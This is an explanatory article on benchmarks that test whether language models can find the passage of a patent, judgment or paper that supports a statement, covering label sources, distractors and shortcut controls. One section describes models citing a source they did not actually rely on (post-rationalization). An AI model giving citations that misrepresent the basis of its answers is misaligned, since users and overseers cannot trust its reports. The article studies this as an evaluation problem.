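# Can language models find the supporting paragraph in a cited document?

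## What passage identification is

Passage identification is the task of finding the passage in a document that supports a given statement. Patent examiners do it when they reject an application, and lawyers do it when they cite a specific page of a judgment. Researchers have tested software on this task for more than a decade, and lately they have tested large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The tester gives the model a statement and a document cited for it (the source document), and the model has to identify the supporting passage. A passage can be a sentence, a paragraph, a page or a marked region of a page, depending on how the tester divides the document.

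### A patent claim and a hundred paragraphs

A patent claim is the single sentence that defines what a patent protects as a combination of features. Each feature is a component, step or property of the invention. *Is It Novel and Why?* (Knappich, Hätty and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim to a text classification method with three features: turning text into tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes), applying a neural network to the tokens, and mapping the result to labels.

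For example, an earlier patent on sorting customer emails might have 100 numbered paragraphs. Paragraph 31 describes cutting each email into word fragments, paragraph 44 describes feeding the fragments to a neural network, and paragraph 58 describes using the network's output to put the email into one of three folders, "invoice", "complaint" or "other". The paragraphs to identify are 31 for the tokens, 44 for the network and 58 for the labels. Each supports the statement that the earlier patent discloses that feature.

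In the dataset that Knappich and colleagues built from European examination records, a patent claim has about six features and the cited earlier patent has about 116 paragraphs. Examiners cite nearly two passages per feature on average.

Paragraphs 31, 44 and 58 are the gold passages, meaning the correct answers for the test. Gold passages are usually ones that an examiner, a judge or an annotator has cited, and these people do not always agree. Distractors are wrong passages that the model could mistake for a gold passage, and they tend to be on the same subject as it.

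Passage identification begins once the document is known. Finding the earlier patent is a separate task, and a rough match of subject may be enough to find it among millions of others. Inside the patent, a rough match is nearly useless because almost every paragraph is about sorting emails by machine. *PANORAMA* (Lim, Nam and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests built from US examination records, separates the two tasks. In one test the model picks the cited patents from eight candidates, and in another it picks the relevant paragraph from a patent it already has.

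Subject matter is a misleading guide within the document too. Suppose the inventors complain in paragraph 12 about the expense of labeling emails by hand to train a neural network. A search for the claim's vocabulary would rank that paragraph high because it contains "neural network" and "label", yet nothing in it maps a network's output to anything. Paragraph 58 describes such a mapping but never uses the word "label". The US patent office's examination manual, in a section reproduced by the intellectual-property firm BlueIron IP, does not require an earlier document to use the same terms as the claim. A passage supports a statement when it gives good reason to accept that particular statement, which is a stricter test than being on the same subject.

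### Grounding: support and dependence

A passage can support a model's statement even if the model didn't use it to produce that statement. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) gives an example from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which documents are fetched and the model writes its answer with them in view. A model is asked for the capital of Germany and given two documents, one stating that the capital is Berlin and one praising Berlin's nightlife. It answers "Berlin" and cites the first. The model may have taken the answer from that document, but the output would be the same if it already had the answer from training and then cited a document that agreed, which the paper calls post-rationalization.

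Wallat and colleagues accept a citation as faithful only if the document was among those the model had retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. Grounding similarly requires that the source support the model's output and that the output depend on the source's content, so that different content would have led to a different output. Either condition can hold without the other. Wallat and colleagues also describe the reverse of the Berlin case, in which a model uses a document while writing its answer and cites it, although the document does not contain the statement.

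In the email example, a model might name paragraph 58 without using its text, because patents of this kind often describe the output step a little past the middle. Checking the answer against the list of gold passages would not reveal this, since 58 is correct. A tester could detect it by replacing the text of paragraph 58 with something about email attachments and asking again. *ProvenAI* (2026) does something similar with whole documents, removing one source at a time and checking whether the answer or its citations change. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) intervenes inside the model instead, on the grounds that a model can write identical text whether it drew on the document or on memory.

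### How patent examiners cite passages

Patent examiners judge a claim against prior art, which is material published earlier. A claim is novel over an earlier document if the document lacks at least one of the claim's features. If the email patent had ended before paragraph 58 and had not mentioned sorting into folders anywhere else, the three-feature claim would have been novel over it.

In the United States, the examiner lists objections and rejections in a document called an office action. Two of the grounds for rejection involve comparing the claim with prior art. Section 102 of the patent statute concerns novelty, and to reject a claim under it the examiner normally has to find every feature in a single document, either stated outright or inherent in what the document describes. USPTO's *2152 Detailed Discussion of AIA 35 U.S.C. 102(a) and (b)* (2013), part of the patent office's manual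 for examiners, cites case law requiring that the features also be "arranged or combined in the same way as in the claim". If paragraphs 31 and 44 described one machine and paragraph 58 described an unrelated one later in the same patent, the patent would contain all three features, but the claim could still count as novel.

Section 103 bars a patent on an invention that is new but would have been obvious to a person skilled in the field. To show obviousness, the examiner may combine several documents and cite each for everything it would reasonably have conveyed to such a person. A gold passage in a patent test that was cited for obviousness may therefore disclose just one feature of the claim, or only suggest it. A reader who expects to find the whole invention there will wrongly conclude that the passage is mislabeled.

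Examiners name paragraphs because a federal regulation requires them to be specific. When an earlier document is complex or describes inventions other than the applicant's, "the particular part relied on must be designated as nearly as practicable" (BitLaw, *37 CFR 1.104*). The rule leaves some latitude. For example, one office action that Lim and colleagues show cites two adjacent paragraphs, a third one further on, and a figure.

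At the European Patent Office, the corresponding document is the European search opinion. An examiner who finds that a claim lacks novelty typically recites it feature by feature, citing after each feature the passages of the earlier document that disclose it. For the email patent, the opinion would look much like the answer above, with 31 after the tokens, 44 after the network and 58 after the labels. The US records in PANORAMA link the cited paragraphs only to the claim as a whole, so a reader has to work out which paragraph goes with which feature.

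### Pinpoint citations in law

A pinpoint citation, or pincite, is a legal citation that names the page or paragraph relied on. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) explains a US example, "217 F.R.D. 309, 322", which cites the case *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg LLC*. The case begins on page 309 of volume 217 of F.R.D., a series of published decisions. Page 322 is the pinpoint, the page that the lawyer offers in support of their statement. Judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union have numbered paragraphs, and the pinpoint is a paragraph number instead.

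Long judgments need pinpoints because a single judgment often settles several questions. Rampisela, Olsen and Colavizza (2026), in *LegalPincite*, a collection of that court's judgments for testing search systems, cite the *Bosman* ruling on the transfer of footballers between clubs. They count at least four legal issues in it:

- when the court has jurisdiction to answer a question from a national court
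- whether the fundamental freedoms of the EU treaties bind private bodies as well as states
- what counts as an obstacle to such a freedom, and what can justify one
- how far the ruling reaches back to transfers agreed before it

A lawyer who cites *Bosman* on retroactive effect without a paragraph number has cited the right document, but the reader must search through three other issues to find the point. The average judgment in the test portion of the collection has about 49 paragraphs and 4,100 words, so citing the whole case does little to narrow the search.

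Sharing a subject with a claim may be an even weaker sign that a passage supports it in law than in patents. Verma notes that two passages can discuss the same legal doctrine but support different propositions, partly because legal arguments often use analogies.

### Four forms of the task

Researchers have turned passage identification into a test in four ways. Applied to the email patent, they look like this:

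| Form | What the model receives | What the model returns |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among given passages | The claim and paragraphs 12, 23, 58, 77 and 90 | One paragraph number |
| Searching a whole document | The claim and all 100 paragraphs | For each feature, one or more paragraph numbers, or none |
| Checking a stated pinpoint | The statement that paragraph 44 discloses the mapping to labels, and the text of paragraph 44 | Yes or no |
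| Answering and citing | The question "How does the system decide where an email goes?" and the whole patent | An answer and the paragraph that supports it |

Lim and colleagues use the multiple-choice form, in which the model chooses from five paragraphs of one cited patent, exactly one of which is gold. The model doesn't have to search the patent and can answer by elimination, and a random guess is right one time in five. Unlike the other forms, this one requires the model to pick a single paragraph. If paragraphs 44 and 58 were both on the list and the examiner had cited only 58 against the claim, the model would have to choose 58 even though 44 also discloses part of the invention.

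When a model searches the whole document, it has no shortlist of paragraphs to choose from. It has to cover a long text without skipping the relevant paragraph and decide how many paragraphs to return. If it returns too few, it misses gold passages, and if it returns too many, the user still has to read much of the patent. It also has to recognise when a feature doesn't appear in the document. Knappich and colleagues also require the model to split the claim into features itself, since in practice nobody supplies the examiner's division in advance.

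To check a stated pinpoint, the model must accept or reject the cited passage without searching for or comparing other passages. In Verma's version, it receives a paragraph of legal writing with one citation marked, together with the text of the cited page, and judges whether the page supports the proposition. Partly relevant pages make this hard because the model has no better page to compare them with. In one of Verma's examples, a court quotes another decision on the duty to harmonise a jury's answers. Verma changes the citation from page 1464, where the quotation appears, to page 1467, where the judges are still discussing the jury's verdict but have moved on to the defendant's business reasons. The model should reject this citation. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) also instructs the model to count a genuine quotation with the wrong page number as a false citation.

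When a model has to answer a question and cite the supporting passage, it writes the statement itself, so it must get both the answer and the citation right and base the answer on the passage it cites. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) poses 1,897 questions about 711 PDF files that average about 41 pages. For each question, the model returns an answer and draws a box around the part of the page that supports it. The main score gives credit only when both are correct, because a model can answer correctly from background knowledge and then box the wrong table. Whether the answer depends on the cited passage is a practical concern here, but not when a lawyer has already written the statement and only wants to find the support for it.

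### Origins

Patent researchers were testing passage retrieval by 2005, but their systems searched a large corpus for passages relevant to a claim. An early version of the task with a single known document comes from CL-SciSumm, a series of shared tasks (open competitions on common data) in computational linguistics that began with a pilot in 2014. As Jaidka, Yasunaga and colleagues (2018) describe in *The CL-SciSumm Shared Task 2018*, each team received a scientific paper and at least ten later papers that cited it, with the citing sentences marked. For each citing sentence, the team's system had to find the text in the cited paper that "most accurately" reflected it, which could be part of a sentence, a full sentence, or up to five consecutive sentences. *Overview and Results* (Chandrasekaran, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2019) defines the text to be found in the same way.

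The organisers wanted to improve automatic summaries. They regarded the sentences in which other scientists cite a paper as the community's summary of it, and wanted to trace each sentence back to its origin in the paper. That purpose explains the verb "reflect", which sets a weaker requirement than "support". When a scientist misreports a cited paper, the text that best reflects the citing sentence is the text that contradicts it.

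## Where the reference answers come from

Most gold passages come from citations that examiners and judges made in their own work, which researchers later turned into an answer key. This provides expert labels at low cost but introduces errors. The conversion can garble what the examiner wrote, and the examiner may never have meant the citation to be exact or complete. Where no such citations exist, researchers pay annotators or have a language model produce the labels.

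### US office actions

Lim and colleagues collected 206,767 US patent examination records for PANORAMA and kept 8,143 of them. Office actions are prose, and examiners organise them differently, so the researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, convert each one into structured data in two passes. In the first pass, the model listed whether the examiner had rejected each claim, on what legal ground, over which earlier patents and for what reasons. The gold passages come from the second pass, in which the model added the numbers of the paragraphs and figures that the examiner had cited from each earlier patent.

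Seven patent professionals then checked a sample of 100 applications with 1,874 claims, with at least three of them reading each document. By majority judgment, GPT-4o had parsed 92.5% of the claims correctly. In more than 130 of the 141 faulty claims, it had recorded the wrong legal ground, which matters little for a passage test because the cited paragraph stays the same. The experts found a more serious error, a wrong or missing patent, in 23 claims (about 1.2%).

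The 92.5% does not cover the paragraph numbers. The experts looked for errors in four fields (rejection status, legal ground, cited patents and reasons), and Lim and colleagues report no check of what the second pass added. An expert reading the reasons would have seen the examiner's paragraph citations, but the published results label that field "reasons_length", apparently a count of the reasons. So nobody has published an error rate for PANORAMA's gold passages. The rate may well be low, since GPT-4o can easily copy four-digit numbers out of brackets, but assigning them to the right patent is harder when an examiner combines three patents in one argument.

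The experts also disagreed with one another. On 32.55% of the claims, at least one of the three differed from the others on some field. Their kappa was 0.751. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, two annotators who each mark 10% of passages as relevant would agree on 82% of passages by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they agree on 91%, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The 0.751 measures how well the experts agreed with one another, not GPT-4o's accuracy. Lim and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to ambiguous office actions.

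Some gold passages would be odd even if the transcription were perfect. The researchers told GPT-4o to expand ranges, so "[0011]-[0016]" becomes six cited paragraphs. In a sample record about a power cord, the examiner cites paragraphs 112 to 119 against claim 1. A PANORAMA question has only one gold paragraph, which could be any of these eight, including one that merely leads up to the relevant disclosure. Against claim 2, which adds a feature to claim 1, the examiner cites paragraphs 120 and 121. Paragraph 115 is a silver passage for claim 2, meaning the examiner cited it in the same office action against a different claim, and it earns half credit. Yet claim 2 includes everything in claim 1, so paragraph 115 may disclose part of claim 2 just as well, and the examiner had no reason to cite it again.

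Lim and colleagues kept only applications that the patent office later allowed without issuing a final rejection. This filter removes cases where the applicant and examiner kept disagreeing about what the earlier patent disclosed, which probably included some of the hardest passages. It also keeps cases where the applicant persuaded the examiner to withdraw the rejection. The gold passage comes from the first rejection, so it still counts as the correct answer even if the examiner later accepted that it did not disclose the feature.

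### European search reports and opinions

Besides the search opinion, European examiners write a search report, which lists earlier documents and the relevant passages in each. The reports are much easier to process than the opinions because the European Patent Office publishes them as structured data. *Comparing Complex Concepts with Transformers*, by Blume, Heidari and Hewel, uses 467,558 citations against first claims, all taken from these reports. But Knappich and colleagues found that only 19% of the passages cited in the search reports also appeared in the opinions.

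One cause is that a search report often pools the passages for several patent claims, so a reader can't tell which passage belongs to which claim. The other is that examiners merge ranges for brevity. Knappich and colleagues give the example of an examiner who writes "10-20" when only paragraphs 10–13, 16–18 and 20 are relevant, which adds three irrelevant paragraphs to the eight relevant ones. Blume and colleagues also describe examiners citing "paragraphs 1-20" for convenience.

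For the email patent in the previous section, a search report might list paragraphs 25–60 against claims 1 to 10, while the opinion would list paragraphs 31, 44 and 58 against claim 1. A model that returned exactly those three for claim 1 would seem to have missed 92% of the report's 36 "gold" passages. The missing 81% in the comparison isn't an error rate, though, since many of those passages presumably support some other claim and are wrong labels only for a test that asks about the first.

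Blume and colleagues avoid the problem by treating all the cited text as one label and ranking whole documents. They argue that a single paragraph rarely covers every aspect of a claim. They also warn that even document labels are provisional, because an examiner may first cite a document as destroying novelty and then withdraw the objection after the applicant's rebuttal.

Knappich and colleagues built their own dataset, FiNE-Patents, from about 65,000 opinions for granted patents, mostly stored as page images. They used an inexpensive text-recognition model and a pattern search to find the roughly 19,000 opinions in which the examiner recites the whole first claim with references in parentheses. A larger model that reads images, Qwen3-VL-235B, then listed each feature with the passages cited after it, and succeeded on about 17,000 opinions. After the researchers removed rejections for obviousness,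 documents they could not obtain and references they could not locate, 4,400 applications remained. Balancing the set by claim length reduced it to 3,658 claims.

Knappich and colleagues call the extraction highly accurate but give no accuracy figure. They consider the examiners' work among the best available because at least three examiners work on each European application. They acknowledge that it contains errors and omissions, some of which are found when competitors challenge a patent after grant.

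### Court judgments

The gold passages in LegalPincite are paragraphs that the Court of Justice of the European Union cited in its own judgments. Rampisela and colleagues took the citations from EUR-Lex, the EU's portal for legal documents, partly through two older datasets. The court gives the paragraph numbers itself, so no model has to interpret prose, but processing the citations still introduced some errors. In the older data, the researchers found citing paragraphs with no pinpoint citation and citations to paragraphs that don't exist, such as paragraph 21 of a judgment with only 20. Parsing errors affected more than 1,400 cases, for instance where software mistook a pinpoint citation for the start of a new paragraph. The researchers repaired what they could and removed citations whose text they could not recover.

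Two legal experts had reviewed a small part of the material for an earlier project. For each pair of citing and candidate paragraphs, they were asked whether the candidate contained the same rule word for word, and whether it contained a different or more expanded version of it. Paragraphs that only reported the facts, national law or the parties' arguments did not qualify. Rampisela and colleagues counted a pair as relevant when both experts had answered yes to at least one of the questions. The experts' kappa was 0.42, far below PANORAMA's 0.751. It is better evidence of how hard passage identification is for people, because these experts were judging whether one paragraph stated the rule in another, while the PANORAMA experts were checking a transcription against its original.

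The review also shows how many relevant paragraphs a court leaves uncited. In the part of the dataset that Rampisela and colleagues set aside for tuning systems, the experts had accepted 409 paragraph pairs as relevant. Only 78 of these were citations the court had made. The other 331, or 81%, involved paragraphs that stated the rule but that the court had not cited there. The proportion would be lower for paragraphs picked at random, because the experts saw only the top ten results of a search system. Judges may also have found their citations by searching EUR-Lex, in which case the gold passages over-represent whatever its search engine ranks high.

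### Citing sentences in science

Scientists' citations give researchers less information than those of examiners or judges. A scientific citation normally names a paper but no page or paragraph, because the usual citation styles don't ask for one. The author may have had in mind a particular sentence, the whole paper, or a memory of having read it, and the published text doesn't record which. Annotators therefore have to reconstruct the passage afterwards.

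*Automatic Related Work Generation* (Li and Ouyang, 2021), a survey of software that drafts literature reviews, describes a cited text span as the text in the cited paper "most related to a given citation". As with "reflect" in CL-SciSumm, an annotator who follows this definition will mark a passage even when nothing in the paper supports the citing sentence. Papers also tend to state their main finding in the abstract, introduction and conclusion, so two annotators can both be right but mark different passages, which an agreement score will count as a disagreement.

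Some researchers use software instead of annotators to label the supporting text. Li and Ouyang describe SERGE, a system whose developers made training labels by automatically selecting the sentences in a cited paper's abstract and conclusion that shared the most wording with the citing sentences. These labels take little work to produce, but they favour passages that repeat the citing author's vocabulary. They also exclude the body of the paper, where the details are.

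### Labels made by masking

Ma and colleagues built CiteVQA by selecting evidence first and then generating questions from it, so its gold passages don't come from existing citations. Software divided each PDF into elements such as paragraphs, tables and figures. A language model collected related elements into an "evidence package", and a model then wrote a question and answer from the package. The researchers kept a question only if a model could answer it from the package alone and could not answer it without a document.

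To decide which elements were essential, they masked one element of the package at a time and had a model try the question again. If the model failed, they labelled the hidden element "crucial evidence". Packages contain 2.57 elements on average, and about 1.6 per question were crucial. They discarded questions with no crucial element.

Masking one element at a time goes wrong when a document states the same fact twice. Suppose an annual report gives revenue for 2024 in a table on page 12 and again in a sentence on page 30, and gives revenue for 2023 only on page 14. The question asks how much revenue grew, and the package contains all three elements:

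| Masked element | What the model can still read | Result | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table, page 12 | 2024 revenue on page 30, 2023 revenue on page 14 | Correct answer | Not crucial |
| Sentence, page 30 | 2024 revenue on page 12, 2023 revenue on page 14 | Correct answer | Not crucial |
| Sentence, page 14 | 2024 revenue, twice | Failure | Crucial |

Going by the labels, the 2023 figure alone would be enough to calculate the growth. If the question had asked only for 2024 revenue, neither copy of that figure would have been labelled crucial, and the question would have been dropped from the test. Masking pairs of elements would catch the duplicate, but a package of ten elements, the largest in CiteVQA, has 45 pairs, and a fact stated three times would still be missed.

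A different error arises if the model that assembled the package included the table but missed page 30. Ma and colleagues mask only elements inside the package, so hiding the table makes the answering model fail, and the table is labelled crucial. A tested model that cites the sentence on page 30 is then counted as missing the table, even though that sentence supports the answer. Their main score reduces this problem by also accepting citations that a judging model rates as supporting the answer. The labels also depend on the answering model, since a stronger one might work out a masked total from the remaining figures.

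Experts with doctorates audited 200 of the questions and rated the quality of the evidence at 4.91 out of 5. This is good evidence that the labelled elements are relevant, but weaker evidence that none are missing, because an auditor would have to read the rest of a 41-page document to find a second copy of the evidence.

One clear advantage of software over people is that it draws the same boundaries every time. Ma and colleagues point to ViDoRe V3, another test on long documents, in which people drew boxes around the evidence. The boxes overlapped by only 0.50 on average, measured as the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes of equal size score 0.50 when each covers two-thirds of the other.

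### Supporting passages that nobody cited

An examiner needs only one good passage to show that an earlier patent discloses a feature, and has no reason to list the others. Knappich and colleagues acknowledge that, in their labels, a citation is reliable evidence that a passage discloses a feature, but a missing citation is weak evidence that it doesn't. If paragraph 77 of the email patent described filing each message under its highest-scoring category, it would support the third feature as well as paragraph 58 does, but it would still count as wrong under the answer key.

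Supporting passages that the examiner left uncited lower measured precision, the share of returned passages that are gold. Suppose a model returns ten passages for a claim. Two are gold, three others support a feature of the claim but were not cited, and five are irrelevant. Measured precision is 20%, but the true figure is 50%. This error penalises thorough models most, because a model that returns only the most obvious passage is less likely to find support that the examiner left out. Knappich and colleagues add scores that give partial credit for passages worded like the gold ones.

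Merged ranges cause the opposite error. If the key includes paragraphs 14, 15 and 19 only because the examiner wrote "10-20", a model gains precision by returning them and loses recall (the share of gold passages it finds) by leaving them out. A dataset can contain both errors, so a low score may be too low or too high. In a multiple-choice test, an incomplete key can cause a correct option to be marked wrong.

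### Before trusting a set of labels

The most useful check is to read a sample of the reference answers. If someone checks 50 randomly chosen items against their source documents and finds that the gold passage supports the statement every time, the error rate is probably below 6% (as a rule of thumb, the upper limit is about 3 divided by the sample size). Finding correct passages that were never labelled requires a second sample. The tester can collect passages that a good model returned but that were marked wrong, mix them with gold passages, and have a qualified reader judge them all without knowing which are which. The share of "wrong" passages that the reader accepts estimates how often the test penalises a correct answer.

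The dataset's documentation should also specify which field an accuracy figure covers, because a high figure may apply to a field that the test never uses, as with the legal grounds in PANORAMA. It should make clear whether a kappa measures agreement on a clerical check or on a judgment of support. It should also explain how the builders treated ranges and which cases they filtered out, because a test made from tidy cases will overstate how well a model will do on untidy ones.

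Human baselines are harder to find. Lim and colleagues leave it to future work to measure how difficult their tasks are for experts, and so do Knappich and colleagues. The experts who worked on LegalPincite and CiteVQA judged labels but did not take the test themselves. The highest attainable score is therefore unknown. A model that scores 75% is about as good as an examiner if two examiners would choose the same paragraph for 80% of claims. If they would agree on 98%, the model makes more than ten times as many mistakes as an examiner.

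## Wrong passages and shortcuts

The wrong passages in a test, called distractors, largely determine how hard it is to find the gold passage, which the test counts as correct. If the distractors are poor, a model can pick the gold passage without understanding it. Stray clues in the text can also reveal the answer. A tester can find many of these shortcuts by rerunning the test with part of the input removed.

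### Four kinds of distractor

Suppose the question is which paragraph of the email patent discloses the claim's second feature, "applying a neural network to the tokens", and the answer is paragraph 44. The table shows an invented example of each kind of distractor, with the number of the feature's four main words (applying, neural, network, tokens) that it contains in some form.

| Paragraph | Role in the question | Text | Shared words |
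|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | Gold passage | "The system feeds the word fragments to a neural network." | 2 |
| 90 | Random paragraph | "The server may stand in a rack with a backup power supply." | 0 |
| 45 | Neighbour of the gold passage | "The network may have more layers where the volume of mail is high." | 1 |
| 12 | Same vocabulary | "Before a neural network can sort emails, staff must apply labels to thousands of them by hand." | 3 |
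| 58 | Cited for something else | "The email goes to the folder with the highest output: invoice, complaint or other." | 0 |

A program that only counts shared words would correctly choose paragraph 44 from a list of 44, 45, 58 and 90, but it would choose wrongly if the tester added paragraph 12. It would also fail on the third feature, because paragraph 12 mentions labels and paragraph 58 does not. A score of 80% against random distractors may therefore be no better than 60% against distractors with the same vocabulary.

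Random distractors are often too easy because many paragraphs in a patent could not support any claim. In a sample record from Lim and colleagues, paragraph 4 is only the heading "2. Related Art". A random draw can return such a paragraph unless the tester filters them out, and a model can rule it out without reading the claim.

Neighbouring paragraphs are harder because they usually describe the same part of the invention. A paragraph that the examiner cited for something else is also hard because it discloses something that mattered in the examination, so a model can't dismiss it as background. PANORAMA's questions use all four kinds.

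The more similar a distractor is to the gold passage, the more likely it is to support the statement too. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) deals with long documents that give the same fact more than once. It checks whether a passage by itself states the fact, with the same entity and the same values, and a tester could apply this check to each distractor. A distractor that passes is a second gold passage, and the tester should remove it or accept it as correct.

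### Word overlap in court judgments

Rampisela and colleagues measured how often a wrong paragraph shares more words with the citing paragraph than the right ones do in real court judgments. They compared 69 citing paragraphs, which had both the court's own citations and experts' labels, with about 471,000 candidate paragraphs each. They scored each candidate by ROUGE-L recall, the share of the citing paragraph's words that appear in the candidate in the same order, even if other words come in between. For about 67% of the citing paragraphs, at least one non-relevant candidate scored higher than every relevant one.

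For example, a court might rely on an earlier ruling that a club may not demand a transfer fee after a player's contract has expired. Suppose a paragraph of the earlier judgment begins "The player argues that" and then gives the rule in the same words. It scores 1.0, the maximum, even though it only reports one party's argument and is not authority for the rule. The paragraph in which the earlier court decides the point may use different words and score 0.5.

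The rate would probably be lower when the cited judgment is already known. Each citing paragraph had a handful of relevant paragraphs and hundreds of thousands of non-relevant ones, so at least one non-relevant paragraph was likely to score high. A single judgment contains far fewer of them. Rampisela and colleagues also treated unjudged paragraphs as non-relevant, though some of these may state the rule. To reduce this problem, they chose citing paragraphs that experts had reviewed, but the review was far from complete.

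### Clues in the text

A court often names its source in the sentence that relies on it, for example "see judgment in *Bosman*, paragraph 31". Most paragraphs in the EU court's judgments begin with their number, so a program can match "paragraph 31" to the text that starts with "31" without comparing what the two paragraphs are about. Garneau, Palmer Olsen and colleagues, in *Combining Network and Text to Provide Legal Pincites* (2024), discovered this leak in a dataset that some of them had helped to build. When they removed the numbers, their system's mean average precision fell by a third, from 0.489 to 0.325. (This score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the system ranks the relevant paragraphs nearer the top.)

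For LegalPincite, Rampisela and colleagues masked the citing text by deleting case titles, case numbers, paragraph numbers and party names, which they found using search patterns and a model trained to recognise names in legal documents. They then ran four keyword-based search methods on the original and masked text. The scores below are for one-paragraph queries. Like the earlier scores, they run from 0 to 1 and are higher when the supporting paragraph ranks higher.

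| Search method | Cited case, original | Cited case, masked | Cited paragraph, original | Cited paragraph, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 0.622 | 0.604 | 0.463 | 0.555 |
| BM25 | 0.255 | 0.202 | 0.462 | 0.557 |
| LMIR | 0.657 | 0.557 | 0.429 | 0.536 |
| DPH | 0.611 | 0.513 | 0.446 | 0.528 |

Masking lowered all four scores for finding the cited case, as expected if names had helped identify it. But it raised all four for finding the cited paragraph. Masking made little difference when the query was a whole judgment. Three scores fell by less than 0.01, and BM25's rose from 0.070 to 0.101.

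Rampisela and colleagues suggest that citation details are partly noise in a search for paragraphs. A case name in the query probably attracts every paragraph that mentions the case, while the cited paragraph seldom names its own case. Paragraph numbers did help, since removing only the numbers at the start of paragraphs lowered all four paragraph scores by between 0.025 and 0.079. Masking therefore removes both a useful clue and a harmful one, and a tester has to remove them separately to measure the effect of each. A language model may also respond differently from keyword search. If the statement includes "paragraph 31" and the document has numbered paragraphs, the model can find the right paragraph from the number alone.

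A test can also be too easy because its pool of candidates leaves out most of the wrong answers. According to Rampisela and colleagues, the public datasets for finding cited paragraphs left out every paragraph that neither cites another nor is cited, although these make up most of a judgment. In the email example, a pool of cited paragraphs would contain only paragraphs 31, 44 and 58, and a random guess would be right one time in three instead of one in a hundred. LegalPincite includes all paragraphs in its pool.

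A model can score well on a test by reproducing the assumptions built into the search tools that selected the candidates. Chikkamath, Andersson and Endres (2026), in *Evaluating Prior Art Search with Large Language Models*, make this criticism of PatentMatch, a multiple-choice test on matching whole patents. Its builders selected candidates by keyword ranking, by similarity between numerical representations of the text, and by patent classification codes. If the distractors in a passage test are chosen for their high keyword scores, keyword search will do badly by design, so its failure would be weak evidence that the test requires understanding.

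### A classifier that never saw the prior art

A statement can itself contain clues to the right answer. Knappich and colleagues found some in FiNE-Patents, where models judge whether a claim is novel over an earlier patent. The "not novel" examples are claims as first filed, which an examiner had rejected, and the "novel" examples are claims as granted. Applicants usually add limitations to get past a rejection, so granted claims tend to be longer. Granted claims also had an average of 12.1 reference numerals (numbers that refer to parts of a drawing), against 0.3 in claims as filed. To remove these clues, the researchers deleted the numerals and balanced the two groups by length.

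They then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on the claims in their training set. They didn't give BERT the earlier patents, so it had no basis for judging novelty. It was still right on 75.2% of the test claims, compared with about 50% for guessing. To find out what BERT might be using, the researchers trained a simpler statistical model whose weights they could inspect. This model was right on 66.3% of the claims, partly by using words that narrow a claim, such as "wherein" and "characterized", as well as punctuation, the number of features and the technical field.

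All the language models tested did worse than BERT, even when given the earlier patent. The best of them, the 2026 model Qwen3.5-397B, scored 70.7% with several of its attempts combined.

To check whether the language models relied on the same cues, Knappich and colleagues built an adversarial test set, made up of cases chosen to defeat a particular shortcut. They kept only the test claims that BERT had got wrong and balanced them, which left 278 claims, half of them novel. BERT scores 0% on this set by construction, and a model that depends on the same cues should do much worse on it than on the full test. The language models' scores held up:

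| Model | Full test | Adversarial set |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, claim only | 75.2% | 0.0% |
| Simpler statistical model, claim only | 66.3% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 61.4% | 62.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 65.1% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, single attempt | 69.1% | 65.1% |

With 278 claims, the margin of error is nearly six percentage points either way, so the drops of two and four points may be due to chance. The language models were probably robust because nobody had trained them on these labels. BERT could learn from more than 1,400 examples that "wherein" goes with a granted claim, while the language models had only their instructions and the case they were given.

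As further evidence, Knappich and colleagues note that the language models agreed with BERT less often than chance on the adversarial set. This adds little, because BERT is wrong about every claim in the set, so any model that is right more than half the time must disagree with BERT more than half the time.

The adversarial set also excludes only the shortcuts that BERT used. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) shows that a stronger model can find others. Ovcharov took 11,990 four-option questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges and removed those that Claude Haiku 4.5 could usually answer from the options alone. Without seeing the question, Haiku scored 20.4% on the remaining 8,128, below the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-5.6, tested in August 2026, scored 51.5% in the same test.

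Removing the earlier patent is a more direct check. When Knappich and colleagues removed it, Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell from 61.4% to 53.7%, so the model could learn little from the claim alone. They report this test only for their smallest model, and Ovcharov found the largest effects in the most capable models he tested.

A test in which models give only a verdict therefore needs a baseline classifier that is given only the claim. Without that baseline, readers can't tell whether a score of 70% came from comparing the claim with the prior art or from picking up on how the claim is worded. The problem extends beyond European patents. Knappich and colleagues trained a claim-only model on PANORAMA's verdict task, and it outscored most of the language models that Lim and colleagues had tested on that task.

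Verdict scores are also a poor measure of whether a model can find passages. Qwen3-30B judged 61.6% of the claims in FiNE-Patents correctly when given the examiner's passages, about the same as when it had to find the passages itself.

BERT's success is not evidence against passage tests, however. The word "wherein" may help a model predict that the patent office granted a claim, but it doesn't help the model tell whether paragraph 44 of another document discloses the neural network. The shortcuts in a passage test are more likely to be in the passages, so finding them requires different controls.

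### Control runs

A control run measures how well a model or a simple program does without information that the task is supposed to require. Three are useful for passage tests:

| Control run | Input in the email example | What a high score would suggest | Published for passage tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options without the statement | Five paragraphs and no claim | Gold passages differ from distractors in style, length or position | None known |
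| Statement without the document | The claim, and the fact that the patent has 100 paragraphs | The model remembers the examination record or guesses from position | None known, though some tests have run it on verdicts or answers |
| Word overlap only | The claim and the paragraphs, compared by a word-counting program | Shared vocabulary is enough | FiNE-Patents and LegalPincite |

**Options without the statement.** The most important missing run for PANORAMA is one in which the model is given only the candidate paragraphs, because a cited paragraph may be recognisable on its own. Examiners tend to cite concrete descriptions of how something works, and a model that has learned this pattern could prefer such a paragraph to a heading or a complaint about costs. The tester would have to remove the application's title and abstract as well as the claim, since Lim and colleagues supply all three.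 The run would be especially informative for the models they trained on PANORAMA, which may have learned what cited paragraphs look like.

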